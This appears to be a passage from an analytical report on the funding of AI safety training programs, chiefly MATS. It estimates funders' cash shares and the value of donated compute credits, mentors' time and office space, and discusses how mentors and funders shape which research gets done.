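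| Money counted | Self-description | Origin | Donors' stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three funders' AI safety grants, 2025 | 1% | 92% | 91–92% |
| MATS's recorded grants | Less than 1% | 97% | 96–97% |
| SFF's 2026 round | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| SFF's 2026 grant to AI Safety Camp | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| SFF's 2026 grant to IAPS | 0% | 0% | 98% |

A funder's self-description is the least useful of the three, because a funder can drop a label without changing its grants. Its origin is easy to check but doesn't account for donors who join later, as Moskovitz did at SFF. The donors' reasons for giving are the most relevant to whether the money will continue, but they are also the hardest to establish, since donors can have several reasons and may emphasize different ones in public.

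### Does the funding reveal the programs' aims?

Some people think the funding shows that AI safety training still depends on effective altruism. Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of MATS's cash in 2025, and a program in that position has strong reasons to keep its funder happy. Coefficient Giving can also influence the field without giving instructions, because it can choose programs whose aims it already likes, and the others will tend to stay small or close. EA Funds hoped people would become more willing to disagree with Coefficient Giving, which suggests that some were holding back.

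The opposing argument is that a donor's history is weak evidence of a program's current aims. Forbes India says that OpenAI and Anthropic were also founded partly on effective altruist principles, but this would be a poor guide to what either company does today. Grantmakers can also disagree with donors. Moskovitz has stressed that Coefficient Giving's staff hold a range of opinions and that many disagree with him. A program's staff are further removed from the donor than the grantmakers are, and its students are further removed still.

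Concern about AI has also spread well beyond effective altruism. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) describes AI safety as having moved from the margins of the technology debate to its center. A student could share Tallinn's concern that AI might kill them, and join MATS for that reason, without having any view on effective altruism.

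I think the first argument is right about money and the second is mostly right about aims. MATS couldn't run at its present size without Coefficient Giving, so it depends on effective altruist funding by two of the three tests. But to find out whether MATS promotes effective altruism, we would have to look at what it teaches, whom it admits and what its fellows do afterwards.

AI Safety Camp offers a little evidence that a program can change funders without changing its purpose. It lost its two largest early funders and still trains people through team projects on AI safety. But the camp costs so little to run that it could ignore its funders' preferences more easily than MATS could.

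## What support is missing from the grant records?

The four funders' lists omit cash from other donors and gifts such as compute credits, desks or mentors' time. Coefficient Giving remains the largest supporter of MATS when these are included. Even with a generous value for mentors' time, it supplied about 81% of what MATS received in 2025, compared with 96% of the cash. The omissions matter much more for AI Safety Camp, where unpaid project leads may have contributed more than any donor.

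### Cash from other funders

Five other funders gave roughly $116 million for AI safety in 2025, compared with about $438 million from Coefficient Giving, SFF and LTFF. It is unclear how much of the $116 million went to training.

| Funder | Estimated AI safety giving, 2025 | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | A running total on its website |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | A plan to give $100 million in 2026 |
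| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | The size of its AI safety program (27 grants) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $10 million | Money raised, but not money spent |
| Manifund | $6 million | Every grant |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, and the donors then pay, so a program's accounts may name the donor or a donor-advised fund instead of Longview. AISTOF pools money from several donors and makes some of its grants through Manifund, so the total probably counts some money twice.

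The four lists will probably cover less of the field in 2026. Longview may direct $350 million that year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. If these forecasts are right, funders outside the four lists will supply about two-fifths of the money, up from a fifth.

Manifund is the easiest of the five to check. It gives budgets to people who know the field and publishes each grant they make, often with their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 of these grants, worth $5.1 million. Between April 2025 and June 2026, these grants included $115,000 for Apart Research and $25,000 for PIBBSS.

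Those grants are small, but they change the recorded shares of programs whose only known funder was SFF. Two LTFF grants from March 2024 also change them, but are easy to miss because LTFF lists them under fiscal sponsors. Zhang and colleagues list Apart's $272,800 under Ashgro and PIBBSS's $103,822 under a charity called Epistea.

| Program | SFF (guaranteed) | LTFF | Manifund | SFF's recorded share |
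|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | $294,000 | $272,800 | $135,000 | 42%, down from 100% |
| PIBBSS | $288,000 | $103,822 | $25,000 | 69%, down from 100% |

Apart's Manifund figure includes about $20,000 from people who gave through the platform without a regranting budget.

The largest known gap is the $40 million or more missing from BlueDot's records. The grant records probably leave out little income from fees, since the best-known programs are free. MATS lists no governments among its cash donors, though one government pays some of MATS's mentors.

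### Grants to participants

LTFF has given MATS's fellows more support than its grants to the program suggest. Its report for May 2023 to March 2024 lists 16 grants to people for research connected with MATS, worth $476,726 in total. That is more than SFF gave the program in 2023, and one and a half times LTFF's only listed grant to the program.

Most of the 16 grants paid people to continue projects they had started as fellows. Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 for four months' work on using debates between AI systems to check their answers. Danielle Ensign received $60,000 for six months of research into the internal workings of a language model. Two recipients are anonymous, but their grant descriptions mention MATS.

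Six of the grants, worth $176,164, date from 2023. Adding them to the program's own grants raises LTFF's recorded share for that year from zero to 5% and lowers Coefficient Giving's from 86% to 81%.

The $476,726 figure is probably too low, because some grant descriptions mention only the research. For example, Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for a project supervised by Neel Nanda, a regular MATS mentor, but it is unclear from the entry whether the project began at MATS. LTFF's previous report, by Bergal and colleagues, covers 327 grants, more than twice as many, and probably includes more people from MATS.

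MATS used to rely on these grants. In spring 2024, fellows who wanted to stay for a four-month extension had to find their own funding, which MATS says generally came from LTFF or Coefficient Giving, and 36 fellows took part. LTFF made seven grants for such work that March and April, averaging about $34,600. If all 36 fellows received that much, funders spent about $1.2 million on the extension that never entered MATS's accounts.

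MATS now arranges the money for extensions itself, so some of the growth in its income since 2024 is probably money that used to go directly to fellows. Coefficient Giving's rising share of MATS's cash may partly reflect the same change, because LTFF's grants to fellows never counted as MATS's income.

Stipends for the main program also didn't go through MATS. Drew, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that AI Safety Support offered fellows $4,800 a month. For 63 fellows over ten weeks, this comes to about $756,000, which is 3% more than the $732,631 that Coefficient Giving awarded AI Safety Support for that cohort, so the award was probably meant mainly for stipends. The match isn't exact, since 24 people in a preparatory phase also received $4,800 each. AI Safety Support was still paying the stipends, by then $12,000 each, for MATS's winter 2024–25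 cohort.

Individual grants still happen. In May 2026, Nanda used his Manifund budget to give $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". The title suggests that the project came from his own group of fellows.

A grant listed under an individual's name can also fund a whole program. LTFF's $61,460 grant to Brian Tan paid for nine months of WhiteBox Research, which was testing a training program in Manila. Someone who sorted LTFF's grants by type of recipient would probably count it as support for one person's career.

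### Cash and credits from AI companies

AI companies give money for safety research, but the records show almost none for training. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which has had more than $10 million since 2023, some of it from philanthropists including Tallinn. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of a total of more than $5 million, all for research projects. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined research too.

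MATS lists no cash from AI companies, but it does list four other gifts from them.

| Date | Company | Gift | MATS's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | API credits (prepaid use of its models in software) | $35,000 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini Academic Program award | $100,000 |
| Nov 2025 | Thinking Machines | Research grants, listed as compute credits | None given |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Pro and Codex access | $120,000 |

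The three estimates total $255,000, while MATS received more than $27 million in cash in 2024 and 2025. The gifts are also small compared with computing costs. OpenAI's comes to $1,000 for each of the 120 fellows MATS planned for in summer 2026, when MATS was offering each fellow a compute budget of $12,000.

MATS doesn't explain how it estimated these values. A company's gift of credits has at least three:

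- **List price** is what an ordinary customer would pay. It is the easiest to find and usually the highest.
- **Cost to the donor** is what the company gives up. If it has spare computing capacity, this may be little more than the electricity. If it has to turn away paying customers, the cost is closer to the list price.
- **Value to the recipient** is the most the program would have paid for the gift. Credits that replace a planned purchase are worth their full price, but credits for a model that nobody needs are worth very little.

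Suppose a company gives a program credits with a list price of $100,000, which is the value it might announce. The fellows use $70,000 of the credits before the rest expire, and supplying those costs the company $20,000. Without the gift, the program would have bought $40,000 of credits. The gift is worth that $40,000 to the program, plus whatever benefit it got from the other $30,000 of use.

Value to the recipient is the best of the three measures for calculating a funder's share, because it is closest to what the same gift would be worth in cash. Cost to the donor better measures the company's generosity. List price is useful mainly as an upper limit.

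Recipients often disagree about what support is worth. After its summer 2023 program, MATS asked fellows how much its coaching service had been worth to them. The average answer was $3,705 but the median was $750, so a few very high answers must have raised the average. A program that surveyed its fellows to value donated credits could get similarly varied answers.

### How much is mentors' time worth?

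Mentors' time is a much larger gift than the credits if it is priced at what senior researchers earn, though it could also be worth less than the credits. It can be estimated with a simple formula:

> Value of mentors' time = mentors × weekly hours per mentor × weeks × value of an hour

The summer 2025 cohort is a good choice because it falls in the year with the best cash data. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 57 mentors worked with 98 fellows for ten weeks. MATS publishes mentoring hours per fellow, and multiplying these by 98 and dividing by 57 gives the average hours per mentor.

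For that cohort, MATS promised each fellow at least an hour a week with their mentor. The only measured figures come from winter 2023–24, when fellows said their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and an average of three. Neither figure includes the time mentors spent choosing fellows or reading drafts on their own.

The value of a mentor's hour is harder to find. SPAR says that it pays neither mentors nor participants, and MATS doesn't mention pay for mentors on its page for the summer 2026 program. A mentor's hour is presumably worth at least the $40 an hour that MATS now pays fellows. One market price comes from AIM-AHEAD, a health research program outside AI safety. Its *Paid Mentorship Opportunities* offers mentors $2,000 per trainee for two meetings a month over eight months. That is $125 a meeting, or the same per hour if each meeting lasts an hour and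 needs no preparation.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours per fellow | 1 (promised minimum) | 2 (2023–24 median) | 6 (2023–24 average, doubled for other work: assumption) |
| Weekly hours per mentor | 1.7 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Total hours over ten weeks | 980 | 1,960 | 5,880 |
| Value of an hour | $40 (fellow's stipend) | $125 (AIM-AHEAD, one-hour meetings: assumption) | $300 (assumption) |
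| **Value for the cohort** | **$39,200** | **$245,000** | **$1,764,000** |

The high estimate is 45 times the low one, so a single figure would be misleading. The $300 hourly rate is based on a mentor who costs their employer about $600,000 for 2,000 hours a year. Some laboratory researchers probably cost more, while many mentors at nonprofits cost much less.

Group meetings could make all three estimates too high. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor for summer 2026, planned to hold a one-hour group meeting each week. With four fellows in the group, the table would count that hour four times.

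In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors surveyed said that taking on another fellow would have reduced the time they spent on their own projects. Kidd, who runs MATS, describes mentors as scarce. If they are, the field may give up more for an hour of mentoring than the mentor's salary suggests.

#### Whose gift is it?

The same hour of mentoring can be a company's gift, a volunteer's gift or no gift at all, depending on who pays for it.

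When an AI company lets its staff mentor during working hours, it donates their salary and overheads for those hours. The company may benefit in return, since fellows can do research it wanted done and may later apply for jobs there. MATS says that people in one large group of projects, with mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI among others, often go on to work at those organizations. But the benefit to recruitment is uncertain, because when MATS followed up with 18 people from the spring 2024 extension, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI laboratory and succeeded.

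If a program pays its mentors, their fees are already part of the spending its funders cover, so adding the value of the mentors' time would count that money twice. Paid mentors give additional support only when they charge less than their usual rate. A mentor who normally charges $200 an hour but accepts $125 gives the program $75 an hour.

A volunteer who mentors in the evenings is giving their own time, so their employer shouldn't get credit for it, even if the program lists the employer's name beside theirs. A list of mentors usually doesn't show which mentors are working on their employer's time.

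Mentors who work at nonprofits complicate this further, because their employers' funders pay their salaries. MATS's mentors have included staff from GovAI and RAND, which have both received large grants from Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient Giving probably paid for some of their time too. MATS's *Jake Mendel* lists a Coefficient Giving grantmaker as a mentor, so MATS's main funder also gives it staff time. The British government also provides staff time through its AI Security Institute, whose researchers mentor some fellows.

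### Office space

Some shared offices provide desks to fellows for free or at a discount, but the available records don't show what these discounts are worth.

During the spring 2024 extension, about 16 of the 36 fellows worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), four from FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. LISA billed each fellow individually, so some of their grant money probably paid for desks. MATS didn't usually pay for outside offices, but some remote fellows got access to FAR Labs or to Constellation, another shared office in Berkeley.

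The value of a subsidized office is the market rent minus what the users pay. Suppose a London desk normally cost $900 a month and LISA charged $500. The discount for 16 fellows over four months would have been $25,600. Even free desks would have been worth only $57,600, about 5% of the estimated $1.2 million in stipends. Free space matters more to a small program that couldn't otherwise afford an office.

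As with mentors, the original donor may be someone else. If a foundation's grant to LISA pays part of LISA's rent, that foundation is partly funding the discount. Kidd also co-founded LISA and sits on its board, so outsiders can't assume that LISA charged MATS's fellows market rent.

### Coefficient Giving's share with in-kind support

Adding all this to MATS's 2025 cash lowers Coefficient Giving's share, but it remains by far the largest funder. The table doubles the estimates for the summer cohort to allow for a winter cohort and for mentoring during extensions. In the high case, it also assumes that the gift from Thinking Machines was worth as much as Google's. It leaves out office space, whose value is probably too small to matter.

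| MATS in 2025 | Cash only | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,891,404 | $20,891,404 | $20,891,404 |
| Compute credits | – | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Mentors' time | – | $78,400 | $3,528,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,891,404** | **$21,069,804** | **$24,619,404** |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 96% | 95% | 81% |
| SFF's share | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI companies' combined share | 0% | 0.6% | 6% |

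The last row assumes that AI companies' staff did a third of the mentoring, which was roughly their share in winter 2023–24. MATS asked mentors that winter to rate how strongly their fellows were motivated by reducing AI risk. In the comments on the retrospective, MATS said that mentors at the leading AI companies supervised 63% of the fellows with low ratings and 27% of the others. The others made up 85% of the cohort, so these mentors supervised about 32% of all fellows.

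Even with the high estimate of hours, mentors' time would have to be worth about $1,700 an hour to match Coefficient Giving's cash. Some people would pay that for advice from the best-known researchers, but it is implausible as an average. The mentors also work for many different organizations, so counting their time would not make any of those organizations MATS's largest supporter.

The ranking of the smaller supporters is much less certain. In the high case, where mentoring one fellow for a summer is worth $18,000, Google's credits plus its staff's time mentoring 11 fellows would be worth more than SFF's $289,000. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, supervised ten fellows on his own in winter 2023–24.

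Counting unpaid work could easily change who ranks as AI Safety Camp's largest supporter. Donors on Manifund were the largest source of cash for its tenth edition, giving $65,500. The edition had 32 projects, each with at least one research lead. If the leads were unpaid and their time was worth $40 an hour, their combined contribution would match the Manifund donations at about 51 hours per project, or a few hours a week over an edition lasting a few months. The camp's cash shares therefore leave out much of the support it relies on.

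### Influence without money

One objection to these calculations is that a mentor's influence doesn't depend on the price of their time. Mentors can influence what fellows study and which applicants get in. A researcher who spends 20 hours with a fellow over the summer gives time worth $800 at the low rate, but may affect the fellow's career more than the foundation that paid the stipend.

MATS's own procedures support this. It chooses mentors first, then selects fellows to fit what the mentors want. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Mentors most often helped fellows shape their projects, but some offered a list of topics or assigned one. For summer 2026, one cybersecurity group planned to choose its fellows' projects and let them decide only the tactics. In the large group with mentors from several companies, Anthropic runs a session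 where researchers pitch projects. The researcher who pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and makes the key decisions.

Mentors also influence who stays past the first 12 weeks, because an extension requires a mentor's endorsement, though *Applying to MATS* says that reviewers who don't know the fellows' identities also assess their work. It estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the time people spend at MATS.

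More money can't always change the mix of research a program supports. A commenter on the winter 2023–24 retrospective argued that MATS should do much more work on AI governance and worried that it was becoming a training program for the big AI companies. MATS replied that it had enough money for its summer plans but not enough governance mentors. It had approached 25 people in governance for its next two cohorts, and only seven others had expressed interest.

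However, no single mentor has much power over the program as a whole. MATS's staff choose the mentors, and 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025, about twice as many as took part. MATS could probably replace most individual mentors. It would have more trouble replacing all the mentors from one company, especially if their research required access to that company's models.

Funders can also influence research through the choice of mentors. Drew and colleagues say that MATS's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors, and that the funding determines how many fellows it can take. A funder could therefore discourage a type of research without discussing a project with a fellow. When money was short in winter 2023–24, MATS's leaders decided how many fellows each mentor could have.

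I think the objection is right about influence, but it doesn't justify putting a higher price on mentors' time. AI companies supplied none of MATS's cash in 2025 and at most about 6% of its total support in the table, yet their staff supervised about a third of the fellows in the one cohort with data. Those figures measure different things, and combining them would hide the difference. A better approach is to publish the share of fellows supervised by each organization's staff next to each funder's share of the cash. MATS could easily calculate this from its own records.
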